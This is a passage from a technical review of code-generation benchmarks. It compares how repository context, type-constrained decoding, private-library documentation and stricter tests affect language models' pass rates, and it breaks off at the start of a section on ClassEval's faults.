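Yang and colleagues compared direct generation with RepoCoder and two methods from 2025, HCP and AlignCoder. In direct generation, the model receives a description of the function, its signature and some information about related interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the descriptions from the reference code. HCP retrieves code and then prunes the less useful parts, while AlignCoder uses a retriever trained to find what the target code needs. The table gives the share of functions that passed.

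| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 48.8% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| RepoCoder | 71.7% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| HCP | 68.9% | 43.2% | 56.0% |
| AlignCoder | 50.3% | 59.4% | 36.7% |

RepoCoder raised all three models' scores by 15 to 23 points. Part of the gain probably comes from the unfinished code in the function's own file, which RepoCoder's usual prompt includes along with the retrieved code.

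Nearly all of GPT-5.4's gain came from functions that had previously failed to build. With direct generation, 36.5% of its functions didn't build and another 14.7% built but failed a test. With RepoCoder, these shares fell to 14.6% and 13.7%. Repository code thus seems to have helped the model mainly with things a compiler checks, such as names and types.

The results also differ greatly by language:

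| Language | Functions | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 252 | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| Java | 234 | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| Go | 464 | 46.6% | 72.2% |
| C++ | 836 | 52.4% | 78.5% |
| JavaScript | 538 | 55.0% | 77.3% |

GPT-5.4 gained nothing in Python, the only language in HumanEval and ClassEval. The other two models gained 4 and 10 points in Python, much less than they gained overall. The Python tasks come from only 13 projects, so these results may partly reflect which projects the researchers chose. Still, the headline increase from 48.8% to 71.7% is a poor guide to how much retrieval would help on a Python benchmark.

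Some of the low scores seem to come from technical faults. HCP with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 3.8% of the Java functions right, compared with 33.3% for the same model without retrieval, and fewer than 5% of its functions built. A problem in how the method passed code to the model, or inserted the answer into the project, is a more likely cause than the extra context itself.

Better results also cost more. Running GPT-5.4 on all the functions cost $46 with direct generation, $165 with HCP and $370 with RepoCoder. HCP came within three points of RepoCoder for less than half the price.

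### Functions written alone and as part of a file

GPT-5.4's best scores on PolyCodeEval were 76.7% on files and 71.7% on functions, even though the files are about thirty times as long. These scores don't show that writing a file is easier than writing a function, because the model used a different tool for each. It got the file score with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can open any file in the repository and edit its work, and the function score with RepoCoder, which runs a fixed series of searches.

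With direct generation, GPT-5.4 also scored higher on files (55.3%) than on functions (48.8%). The prompts differ here, since the prompt for a file includes the file's skeleton and a description of every missing function, which shows what other functions exist and what their signatures are. The scores also weight the code differently, since a file with forty functions counts once in the file score but up to forty times in the function score.

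Yang and colleagues ran a paired test to remove the second difference, using 1,891 functions that the models had written both alone and as part of a complete file. They cut each function out of the model's file, put it into the original project and ran the same tests as for the version written alone. GPT-5.4 got 50.1% of the functions right when it wrote them alone and 55.0% when it wrote the whole file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 40.2% to 51.6%.

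Yang and colleagues attribute these gains to seeing the implementations of related functions in the same file. But the prompt contained only those functions' signatures and descriptions, and the model wrote the implementations itself. The experiment is therefore closer to ClassEval's comparison of generation strategies than to adding project code to a prompt. It may also understate the benefit of writing the whole file, because a function that calls a helper the model added elsewhere in its file fails once it is put back in the original project.

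Access to a repository doesn't guarantee better code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got 56.7% of the files right with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the same model without repository access got 57.3%. The agent's score was lower partly because 20 of its 150 runs crashed or exceeded a ten-minute limit. It got 85 of the other 130 files right, or 65%, though the 20 unfinished files may have been harder. In the files it completed, Yang and colleagues found confused parameter types, calls to undefined methods and misread return values, all of which the agent could have checked in the repository.

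When agents working on the largest tasks received a repository skeleton, Claude Code's share of fully correct repositories rose from 22.4% to 31.0%, and Codex's from 20.7% to 29.3%. Each gain is only five more repositories out of 58. However, fewer repositories built successfully, with Claude Code's build rate falling from 74.1% to 62.1%. A skeleton shows the agent what the rest of the project requires, but the agent's code must also fit the skeleton's fixed structure.

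### The functions it calls or the file it belongs to

PolyCodeEval's retrieval methods may fail to find the code that a function needs. Li, Gao and Zhang (2025) supplied some of the right context directly in *MRG-Bench*. Their benchmark has 383 functions from 22 Python, Java and Go projects created after January 2023, and each function calls at least one other in its repository. The descriptions are the developers' own comments, and the tests run every line of the reference solution.

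The table gives the pass@1 of DeepSeek-Coder-33B with different additions to the comment and signature.

| Added to the prompt | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Signatures of the functions that the reference calls | 13.3% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Full code of those functions | 19.6% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Passages from BM25 search | 13.3% | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| Passages from dense retrieval | 17.1% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
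| Passages from RepoCoder | 15.8% | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| The function's own file, up to 6,000 tokens | 25.5% | 21.5% | 19.6% |

Adding the current file helped most in all three languages, even more than adding the full code of the functions that the reference solution calls. This is surprising because a search is normally meant to find exactly those functions.

One reason may be that a list of called functions leaves out much of what a function depends on. For `due_date`, the list would include `next_open_day` but not the constant `LOAN_DAYS`, so a model could apply the Sunday rule correctly and still use the wrong loan period. For a method of `Desk`, the list wouldn't show what `self.loans` contains. The current file often includes such fields and constants, along with imports and similar functions for the model to imitate.

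Stronger models followed the same pattern. Averaged over the three languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8.6% without context to 32.5% with the current file, and GPT-4o went from 6.4% to 28.9%. Adding the file also increased Claude's lead over DeepSeek-Coder-33B from 2.2 points to 10.3. As CoderEval's results had suggested, missing information can hide much of the difference between a strong model and a weaker one.

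More context didn't help much beyond that. Li, Gao and Zhang gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the code in the function's folder, up to 100,000 tokens, and its average score rose by less than a percentage point, to 33.1%. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did slightly better with just the current file, at about 35%.

RepoCoder helped less in Python than in Java or Go, as it did in PolyCodeEval. The two benchmarks use different models and projects, so the difference is probably not due to one unusual sample. Neither study tests an explanation for it.

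### How much of each definition a model needs

*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) introduced RepoExec, which varies how much of each definition the model sees. It has 355 Python functions, and about 23% of them depend on another file. Every prompt names all the project definitions that the reference solution uses directly. The full version includes their complete code. The medium version removes the bodies of functions and classes but keeps their signatures and docstrings, and the small version keeps only the signatures. RepoExec has no version without these definitions, so it can't show how much they help in total.

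The table gives pass@1 for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Full code | Signatures and docstrings | Signatures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 40.9% | 35.9% | 39.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 38.7% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 27.8% | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

For the larger CodeLlama model, signatures alone worked nearly as well as the full code and halved the average prompt length. Function names probably explain much of this. A model given `is_camel_case(input_string) -> bool` can use the function correctly without its body.

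Oddly, three of these models did worse when the prompt also included docstrings. Hai and colleagues traced this to the format. A function with a signature, a docstring and no body looks exactly like the function the model has to complete. Some models followed the pattern of the earlier functions and left their own function empty too. More than 31% of StarCoder2's answers in the medium version were empty. The experiment was meant to change only the information in the prompt, but it also changed which continuations were plausible.

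As in the DevEval experiment, Hai and colleagues measured what share of the reference solution's project definitions each answer used, which they call the dependency invocation rate. GPT-4o had a rate of 81.4% but a pass@1 of only 37.1%, so it often used the right definitions and still wrote an incorrect function.

The reported correlation between this rate and pass@1 is strong across models, but the two can move in opposite directions when the prompt format changes. When the prompt contained explicit instructions instead of plain code, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 74.8% to 53.3% while its pass@1 rose from 30.3% to 32.3%. The correlation may simply mean that better models score higher on both measures.

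An answer can also pass without using the project's code. In one RepoExec task, the prompt contained `_create_future()`, a function that creates an object and removes unnecessary entries from its debugging information. Two models wrote code that created the object directly, without the cleanup, and both answers passed all the tests. Copying the Sunday rule into `due_date` has the same weakness.

### Rebuilding a file from the rest of its repository

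*ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) went further and gave models nearly all the available context. It takes 366 Python files from 20 popular repositories created after January 2025 and removes each file's imports and function bodies, keeping the signatures and any docstrings. The model has to rebuild the file from the other source files in that part of the project, the documentation, and descriptions of the libraries it uses. The prompts average 71,000 tokens.

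GPT-5 scored highest with this full prompt, passing all the tests for 37.6% of the files and an average of 60.4% of the tests per file. GPT-5 Mini passed all the tests for 33.4% of the files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 29.6%.

Hong and colleagues divide the tests into external ones, which use the file as other files would, and internal ones, which check its private functions and internal logic. GPT-5 passed all the internal tests for 45.7% of files and all the external tests for 35.4%. They conclude that fitting code into a project is harder than writing self-contained logic. Part of the gap may arise because there are more external tests (6,334) than internal ones (4,451), and a longer list is harder to pass completely. The average share of tests passed is less sensitive to this, and by that measure the gap is smaller, with 63.7% for internal tests and 57.2% for external ones.

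ReCUBE tests whether the way a model gets the repository context affects its score. GPT-5 Mini scored 33.4% with all the context in its prompt and 31.2% as an agent that looked for files with ordinary commands. When the agent also had tools that showed which files use the target file, it scored 38.8%, slightly above the larger GPT-5 with all the context in its prompt. ReCUBE has no condition without the repository, so it doesn't measure how much the repository helps.

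The full prompt already contained those other files, so the improvement suggests that GPT-5 Mini had trouble picking out the relevant parts. But the improvement could also have come from the tools, which listed similar files and checked the answer's syntax, or from the agent's ability to work in several steps, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Adding more of the repository made little difference to models whose context window could hold it. For 138 of the files, Hong and colleagues roughly doubled the average context to 146,000 tokens. GPT-5 Mini's average share of tests passed rose by one point. The average for Devstral Small, an open model with a 131,000-token context window, fell by 16 points to 13.7%, largely because 39% of its prompts were too long to process.

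### Code from the future

All these experiments take code from a finished version of the project, but a developer writing a new function has only the code that exists at that moment. In *HumanEvo*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They collected 200 Python and 200 Java functions from accepted changes to 30 open-source projects. For each function, they restored the repository to its state just before a developer added it, then compared results using this version with results using the latest one.

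Searching the latest version of a repository can help a model unfairly. One target function was added to Django, a Python framework for building websites, in January 2019. The search found a similar function from September 2022, which the 2019 developer couldn't have copied, and the model wrote a correct answer. The latest version can also put a model at a disadvantage. When another target function was written in January 2015, the repository contained very similar code, but someone later deleted it.

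Zheng and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4, and found that using the latest version of the repository helped more than it hurt, inflating scores by 10.0% to 61.1% depending on how the model got its context. These appear to be relative increases, so a true score of 20% would become 22% to 32%. The effect was larger for functions with more distant dependencies. With the older version, success rates fell by an average of 14.0% for functions that depend on their own class and by 30.9% for those that call other functions in the same file or elsewhere.

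Later code may also account for some of the benefit of context in other experiments. HumanEvo's range of inflation, 10.0% to 61.1%, allows a rough estimate of how much. On DevEval, gpt-4 scored 17.40% without context and 47.44% with the code above the function. Removing the inflation lowers the second score to between 29% and 43%, so much or most of the gain survives. The same calculation lowers RepoCoder's score on PolyCodeEval from 71.7% to between 45% and 65%, compared with 48.8% for direct generation. The top of HumanEvo's range would therefore eliminate RepoCoder's advantage, but it is the worst case from older models and may not apply to GPT-5.4.

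This problem especially affects ReCUBE. Its most useful tools show which files call the target file, but developers often write those files after the target file. The result is therefore more relevant to someone rewriting an existing file than to someone creating a new one.

### Failures that remain with the context in the prompt

RepoExec comes closest to testing only whether a model can use project code, because the prompt contains every definition that the reference solution calls directly. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@1 of only 42.6%. This is good evidence that supplying the right definitions isn't enough, but the other 57% weren't necessarily failures to use them.

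Some of those functions may have needed information that the prompt lacked. RepoExec supplies dependencies only one level deep, so the model doesn't see the functions that a supplied function relies on. The tests are also demanding, with an average of 99 per function. Language models wrote them, and when an expected result was wrong, the researchers' program replaced it with whatever the reference solution returned. A model can therefore fail because the original function treats an unusual input in a way that the docstring doesn't mention.

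Results from showing models their errors give some support to this explanation. After three rounds of error messages, GPT-3.5's pass@1 on RepoExec rose from 27.0% to 42.0%, with the same project definitions in the prompt. The model could evidently write many of the functions once it knew what was wrong. But a failed test can reveal the expected output, so the messages may have helped the model correct its misuse of the context, or they may have given it details missing from the task description.

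Li, Gao and Zhang used five language models to classify Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers on MRG-Bench as errors about what the function should do or errors about how to do it. They kept the 86.3% of cases in which at least four models gave the same classification. More than 68% of the failures were errors about what the function should do, such as returning 19 June from `due_date` because the loan period was unclear. Adding repository code reduced this share only modestly.

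That fits their finding that the functions a solution calls are less useful than the file around it. The labels are weaker evidence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped label its own errors and the researchers don't report checking the labels against human judgement. The two categories also overlap. A model without `next_open_day` in its context lacks both a rule the function should follow and a convenient way to apply it.

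ReCUBE's prompts are much larger, but they may be incomplete too. About 54.5% of its target files have no documentation, so the model has to infer what a function does from its name, its signature and the code that uses it. If the function is private, code outside the missing file might not use it at all. But models did better on the internal tests, where one would expect missing descriptions to do the most harm. Missing descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's failures, though they could explain many of them.

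Giving prompts to experienced programmers and counting how many functions they get right would directly test whether the prompts are sufficient, but PolyCodeEval, RepoExec, MRG-Bench and ReCUBE don't include such a test. For PolyCodeEval, Yang and colleagues partly checked this by having three models compare each description with the reference code and score it for completeness and clarity. People then revised the descriptions that scored 3.5 or lower. This may be one reason PolyCodeEval's scores are so much higher than those of MRG-Bench, which uses developers' short comments as descriptions, but PolyCodeEval also tested newer models. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it is unknown how much the best current models would still get wrong with good context.

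## What the failures show about private APIs, types and shared state

A pass rate counts an answer as wrong whether the model invented a field name, treated a date as text or misunderstood the task. To tell these cases apart, researchers often look at exceptions, the errors Python raises when a program can't continue. An AttributeError means the code tried to use a field or method that an object doesn't have. A TypeError usually means the code used a value of the wrong type or called a function with the wrong arguments. An AssertionError usually means the code ran but gave the wrong result.

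An exception shows where the program stopped, which may not be where the mistake is. Suppose a model adds a `lend` method to the lending library's `Desk`, and the method stores a single loan under each member's number instead of a list of loans. `lend` runs without error. Later, `can_borrow` calls `len()` on that loan and raises a TypeError, even though `can_borrow` is correct.

Exceptions also don't show whether the model had the context it needed. If `due_date` returns 19 June, the test raises the same AssertionError whether `LOAN_DAYS` was missing from the prompt or was included but not used. And a single mistake can cause many exceptions, since a misspelled field in a constructor breaks every test that uses the field.

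### Checking for the right names

CoderEval and ClassEval each measure whether the generated code uses its surroundings. For CoderEval's Acc@K, Yu and colleagues list the outside types, functions and variables in each reference solution. Acc@K is the share of problems for which every name on the list appears in at least one of the model's K answers. The names don't have to appear in the same answer, so `due_date` would count if one answer used `timedelta` and `LOAN_DAYS` and another used `next_open_day`.

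All three models in the study were best at types and worst at variables in Python, but best at function calls and worst at types in Java. The models didn't see the project's code, so these results mostly reflect how easy the names are to guess. The Python "types" include standard modules such as `os`, which a model can guess without seeing the project, while a variable named `LOAN_DAYS` could just as well have been named `LOAN_PERIOD`. Java code usually has to spell out the types it uses, so it probably depends more on the names of the project's own classes.

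ClassEval's measure, DEP, compares the number of dependencies in the generated methods with the number in the reference methods:

DEP = dependencies in the generated methods / dependencies in the reference methods

ClassEval scores models separately on their use of a class's fields and on their calls to its other methods. Every model scored higher on fields than on method calls. GPT-4 led the other models by at least 12.6 points on fields and 6.3 on method calls.

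ClassEval concludes that models generate code that uses fields more easily than code that calls methods. Part of the difference may be style, though. A method often can't work without the field that holds its data, but it can repeat a helper method's logic instead of calling the helper. If `lend` checked the borrowing limit itself instead of calling `can_borrow`, it would lose credit for the missing call but could still pass every test.

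Acc@K and DEP share this flaw, because a correct solution may use different names from the reference. A wrong solution can also use all the expected names. The faulty `can_borrow` that counts members instead of books uses both expected fields, so it gets a perfect DEP score for fields.

### Misreading the structure of a field

Du and colleagues give a real example of this kind of mistake. One ClassEval class judges whether a person's body mass index is normal, and its constructor stores the normal ranges in a list of two dictionaries:

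```python
self.BMI_std = [
    {"male": [20, 25]},
    {"female": [19, 24]}
]
```

GPT-3.5 looked up the range with `self.BMI_std[0][self.sex]`. This works for men but raises a KeyError for women, because the key "male" is in the first dictionary and "female" is in the second. The reference solution selects the dictionary that matches the person's sex.

ClassEval's prompt includes the constructor, so GPT-3.5 had the information it needed. It chose the right field but got the structure of the data inside it wrong. Neither the field's name nor a count of field accesses reveals that structure. The code would still have passed a set of tests with only male patients.

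### Errors in invented and real classes

Du and colleagues sorted the errors of all 11 models by exception type. AttributeErrors made up 51.6% and TypeErrors 31.9%. The seven types in their chart add up to 99.9% and don't include AssertionErrors. Some classes very likely returned wrong results, so the count probably leaves out failed assertions. If so, AttributeErrors and TypeErrors caused most of the crashes, but not necessarily most of the failures.

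Rahman and colleagues counted exceptions for seven newer models, including GPT-5, on ClassEval and on their real classes. Chen and colleagues had people label the causes of 500 failures on ClassEval-Pro. The table's second column combines AttributeErrors and TypeErrors, and the third gives AssertionErrors. For ClassEval-Pro, they show the shares that annotators labeled dependency errors and logic errors.

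| Classes and models | Fields, methods and types | Wrong results or logic |
|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, 2022–2023 models | 83.5% | Apparently not counted |
| ClassEval, 2024–2025 models | 4.5% | 71.8% |
| Real classes, older half, 2024–2025 models | 71.6% | 5.3% |
| Real classes, newer half, 2024–2025 models | 69.5% | 17.6% |
| ClassEval-Pro, 2025 models | 38.0% | 56.2% |

The first two rows seem to show that models have moved from wrong names to wrong logic. If AssertionErrors are left out to make the comparison fairer, AttributeErrors and TypeErrors account for about 16% of the newer models' errors on ClassEval, still far below 83.5%. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two studies used different tests. Some of the older models were also very weak, and a model that leaves a class unfinished causes an AttributeError whenever a test calls a missing method.

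On real classes, the same newer models mostly made errors with fields, methods and types. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with object structure and with keeping types consistent. But their prompts left out the constructor's body and the rest of the repository, so even a model that understands objects well could guess a hidden field name wrong and cause an AttributeError. The real-class tests they inspected also had many type checks and relied on outside packages, which makes such errors more likely.

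Two of their other results fit the idea that the models lacked the right names. Fuller docstrings didn't significantly change the mix of errors in any of 28 comparisons, as expected if docstrings rarely mention private names. Examples from other projects reduced errors by 13% across three models, but ImportErrors rose from 2 to 7 and KeyErrors from 11 to 16. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models copied imports and dictionary keys that didn't exist in the new class, which is plausible, though these counts are very small.

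NameErrors, which occur when code uses an undefined name, made up 14.4% of errors on ClassEval and less than 0.3% on real classes. The researchers suggest that surrounding project code helps models use names correctly, but this explanation is less convincing because the models never saw any surrounding code.

### Labels based on causes

The ClassEval-Pro labels avoid some of the problems with counting exceptions, because three annotators examined the prompt, the code and the error to decide the cause of each failure. In one failure, the method `base_select` should have read the name of a database table from a field, but the model made the table a required argument, which broke existing calls to the method. The annotators labelled this a dependency error. In another, a method raised a ValueError where the task required a KeyError, which they labelled a logic error. An exception count would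 have grouped this failure with those caused by invalid values.

The sample probably understates dependency errors, however, because Chen and colleagues included only classes in which at least one method worked. A missing import or a badly wrong constructor can break every method, which would exclude the class.

The mix of errors also varied with the generation strategy. Dependency errors made up 53% of failures when the model wrote one method at a time and saw its earlier methods, compared with 44% when it wrote the whole class at once. With bottom-up generation, 67% of failures were logic errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that planning the order of the methods preserves the dependencies between them but doesn't fix the logic. That may be right, but they took each strategy's failures from the model that did best with it, so differences between models could explain some of the pattern.

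Newer models seem to use names and types much more reliably when the prompt provides them, as it does in ClassEval. When the prompt leaves them out, as it does for the real classes, even GPT-5 makes the kinds of errors that were most common in 2023.

### What a compiler checks

In Java, C# and TypeScript, a compiler checks types before the program runs. If the lending library were written in one of these languages, the compiler would check that a `Loan` has a field called `due`, that the program can subtract its value from another date, and that `days_late` returns a number. It would also check that every call passes the right number and types of arguments. If a model wrote `loan.deadline`, the code would fail to compile even if no test used the function.

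By default, Python doesn't check types or attribute names before code runs. It doesn't enforce the annotation in `days_late(loan: Loan, today)`, and `loan.deadline` crashes only when a test reaches that line. A wrong name in a rarely used branch can therefore go unnoticed in Python but not in Java. The same mistake can also be counted as a different type of error in each language. Some of the build failures in PolyCodeEval, for example, would probably have been AttributeErrors or TypeErrors in Python.

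Type checks would not catch all of these mistakes. The faulty `can_borrow` would compile because it compares two integers. The body mass index mistake would usually compile too, if the field were typed as a list of dictionaries with string keys. A type check would also accept a two-week loan period, which is a valid number of days.

HumanEval hardly tests type constraints. Its functions mostly take numbers, text and lists, which work the same way in every Python project and are very common in training data. No problem requires a type like `Loan`, whose fields a model can learn only from the project.

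### Type-constrained decoding

Even simple types can cause compile errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection of short problems. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

Their method, type-constrained decoding, prevents type errors while the model is writing:

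1. The model proposes the next token.
2. A checker works out whether the program so far, with this token added, could still become a complete program without type errors.
3. If it couldn't, the checker rules out the token and the model proposes another.
4. The model may stop only when the program is complete and its types are correct.

An ordinary compiler can't do the second step because it only checks finished programs. The checker has to track every variable and its type, and determine whether a half-written expression can still produce the type required at its position.

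In one problem, a function must check whether a piece of text is a whole number. CodeLlama 34B converted the text to a number called `num` and began the call `parseInt(num`. It then continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile because `parseInt` takes text. Since `num` is a number, the checker searches for operations that turn a number into text, such as `.toString()`. It allows that continuation and rejects `, 10)`. The model then generated `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

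The table gives the results on HumanEval. Mündler and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 159 problems, or 636 per model.

| Model | Compile errors, ordinary | Compile errors, constrained | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
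| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Compile errors fell by about 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, whereas perfect syntax checking would have removed only 9% and 5%. But pass@1 rose by no more than 2.4 points on HumanEval, partly because the stronger models made few compile errors to begin with. Fewer than 3% of Qwen2.5 32B's ordinary answers failed to compile.

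For weak models, most of the repaired programs were still wrong. Across both benchmarks, Gemma 2 2B had 99 fewer compile errors, but its pass rates imply only about 15 more correct answers. Qwen2.5 32B had 21 fewer compile errors and 15 more correct answers. A type error is thus more often the only fault in a strong model's code than in a weak model's.

These gains may be slightly too high. The checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every ordinary answer that compiled and used the constrained method only to retry the rest. A second attempt might have fixed some of those even without the checker. The method increased the typical time per problem by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

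It helped more when the model had to repair a program that didn't compile, given the compiler's error message. Pass@1 on these repairs rose by a relative 37% on average. CodeLlama 34B, for instance, went from 17.5% to 27.4% on HumanEval.

None of these tests involves a project's own types, where the method could be more useful. If the checker had the definition of `Loan`, it would reject `loan.deadline` and leave the model few options besides `book_id` and `due`, which would supply some of the information missing from the prompt. But it couldn't lead the model to use `next_open_day`, because ignoring the Sunday rule isn't a type error.

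### Libraries that a model has never seen

Experiments on private libraries test more directly whether a model can use unfamiliar code. Companies often write libraries for internal use, and models can't learn these from public code. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced three benchmarks that imitate this situation. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), by the same team, added a harder one.

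Two of the benchmarks, MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval, use renamed public libraries and have 101 problems each. For MonkeyEval, the data-analysis library pandas was renamed "monkey", its `DataFrame` became `KnowledgeFrame`, and the function `isin` became `iscontain`. The documentation was also reworded so that models couldn't recognise it. BeatNumEval does the same with the mathematics library NumPy.

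The other two benchmarks use TorchData, a real library released in May 2022, which is later than the training data of the models in the study. TorchDataEval has 50 fairly simple problems, and about 90% of them need only one or two of the library's functions. TorchDataComplexEval has 50 problems adapted from real projects, which often need more than ten functions.

Renaming shows how much a model relies on memory, because the underlying problems stay the same. Without documentation, CodeGen 2B solved 37% of the original pandas problems on the first try and 4.65% of the renamed ones. The correct documentation raised the score on the renamed problems only to 7.23%, so reading about a function helped this model far less than having seen it many times in training.

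Part of that gap may come from the test's use of unnatural names like `KnowledgeFrame`, since a model with a strong tendency to write pandas code is likely to use the pandas names instead. The added documentation may also have contributed. On the original pandas problems, adding correct documentation lowered CodeGen 2B's score from 37% to 32%, and adding examples as well lowered it to 25%. The longer prompt itself seems to have hurt the model's performance.

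Codex, a much stronger model, benefited more. The table gives its pass@1 with four kinds of prompt. A documentation entry contains a function's name, signature and short description.

| Benchmark | No documentation | Correct entries | Correct entries and examples | Two entries found by search, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchDataEval | 8.1% | 44.1% | 44.8% | 24.8% |
| TorchDataComplexEval | 6.1% | 9.0% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
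| MonkeyEval | 3.4% | 15.9% | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| BeatNumEval | 20.2% | 31.5% | 32.8% | 20.3% |

On the simple TorchData problems, the correct entries raised Codex's score more than fivefold, so missing information had caused many of its failures. But Codex still failed more than half the time even with them in the prompt. On the complex problems, the entries alone helped little and examples helped more, since a signature doesn't show how to combine several functions.

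The search results support this. Two entries can't cover a problem that needs ten functions, yet Codex scored 13.3% on the complex problems when given two entries with examples, close to the 15.8% it scored with all the correct entries and examples. The examples may have shown it how the library works in general. With only 50 problems, though, the difference between the two scores means little.

Other parts of the documentation were less useful. On TorchDataEval, CodeGen 350M scored 4.4% without documentation, 7.2% with the basic entries and 13.1% with examples. It scored 4.0% when given only the descriptions of each function's parameters.

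Zan and colleagues also separated failures to call the function from incorrect calls. When the prompt contained the correct entries, weaker models often didn't call the function at all, while stronger models' failures were mostly incorrect calls. This resembles the change in errors on ClassEval.

Zan and colleagues also improved CodeGen by training it further on code from 31 public libraries, with the documentation of the relevant functions placed before each piece of code. With the correct documentation entries, the 2B model's score rose from 18.8% to 33.3% on TorchDataEval and from 7.2% to 13.5% on MonkeyEval. The training didn't include the private libraries, so the model must have improved at something more general. It may have become better at using documentation, as Zan and colleagues conclude, or simply at programming in Python, since it also saw a lot of extra code.

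Among 11 models, those that did well on HumanEval also tended to do well on the TorchData benchmarks. A benchmark of standalone functions can therefore rank models sensibly on private code while greatly overstating how often they succeed at it.

### Private libraries in 2026

Newer research suggests that documentation is still not enough. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that models often called functions from two recently released libraries incorrectly, even with the exact specifications in the prompt. Its method, PriCoder, generates practice problems and solutions for a particular library and trains the model on them. The training substantially improved the models' use of the library and largely preserved their general programming ability.

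*Learning from Execution* (2026) also reports that models given documentation misuse private functions or invent ones that don't exist. It attributes these errors to retrieval, in which the model rereads the documentation for each task and gains no lasting familiarity with the library. It proposes a memory of earlier attempts, with successful programs as examples and failed ones as warnings.

Both approaches do more than add definitions to a prompt, and both have practical drawbacks. A company that uses PriCoder has to train a model on its own library, and probably retrain it when the library changes. A memory of past attempts avoids this but depends on running the code and recognising failures. A function that returns the wrong date without raising an error could enter the memory as a good example.

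## Audits of tests, specifications and leaked answers

Some of the gap in scores between HumanEval and the context-dependent benchmarks could come from flaws in the benchmarks. Tests that miss errors raise a model's score, as do answers that the model saw in training. Descriptions that leave out a requirement lower the score, because the model fails tests it had no fair way to pass. If HumanEval had mostly weak tests and leaked answers, while ClassEval and CoderEval had mostly incomplete descriptions, the measured gap would be wider than the real one.

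### Tests that accept wrong answers

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus to find wrong answers that HumanEval's tests had accepted. It creates new tests in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests, then suggests about 30 difficult inputs.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs to produce about 1,000 more, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
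3. The program discards inputs that the function doesn't have to handle, such as a negative number where only positive ones make sense. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit rules of this kind for 83 of the 164 problems.
4. The program runs the model's function and the reference solution on the remaining inputs. If any result differs, the model's answer fails.

The result is HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as the original.

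Problem 58 is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python collection with no guaranteed order. The original tests had answers such as `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`. Python happens to keep those small sets in order, so the function passed. When both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`, the function failed because the order was wrong.

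With one fixed answer per problem, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the new tests, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Across 26 models, Liu and colleagues report relative falls of up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. The fall is probably larger for pass@100 because a hundred attempts give a model more chances to produce a wrong function that passes weak tests. Some models lost much less, such as Phind-CodeLlama, whose pass@1 fell by only 6%. It trailed ChatGPT on the old tests and overtook it on the new ones, though the gap was at most about six problems on either set.

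The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ down to about 16 tests per problem, GPT-4 scored only 78.0%. When they kept just enough tests to reach the same branches of the reference solution, it scored 86.0%, barely below its score on the original HumanEval. Branch coverage is therefore a poor measure of whether tests catch wrong answers. Both CoderEval and ClassEval use it as evidence that their tests are good, so their scores may also be too high.

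This makes it hard to say how much weak tests widened the gap in 2023. GPT-4 scored about 23 points lower on ClassEval's methods than on HumanEval's functions, and stricter tests would have lowered the HumanEval score by about 12 points. But ClassEval has about as many tests per method as HumanEval had per function, so stricter tests would probably have lowered the ClassEval score too. The question matters less for current models, because their scores above 90% already come from HumanEval+.

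Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One is meant to check whether a date is valid, but it rejects the 31st of every month because a pair of brackets is missing. None of the original tests included such a date, so the mistake didn't affect scores. EvalPlus, however, takes its expected results from the reference solutions, so the mistake would have made every correct answer fail. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote and tested all the solutions first. RepoExec's tests also rely on reference solutions, so they carry a similar risk.

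### The faults in ClassEval

ClassEval's hand-written tasks have faults of their own. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* sorts them into three kinds:

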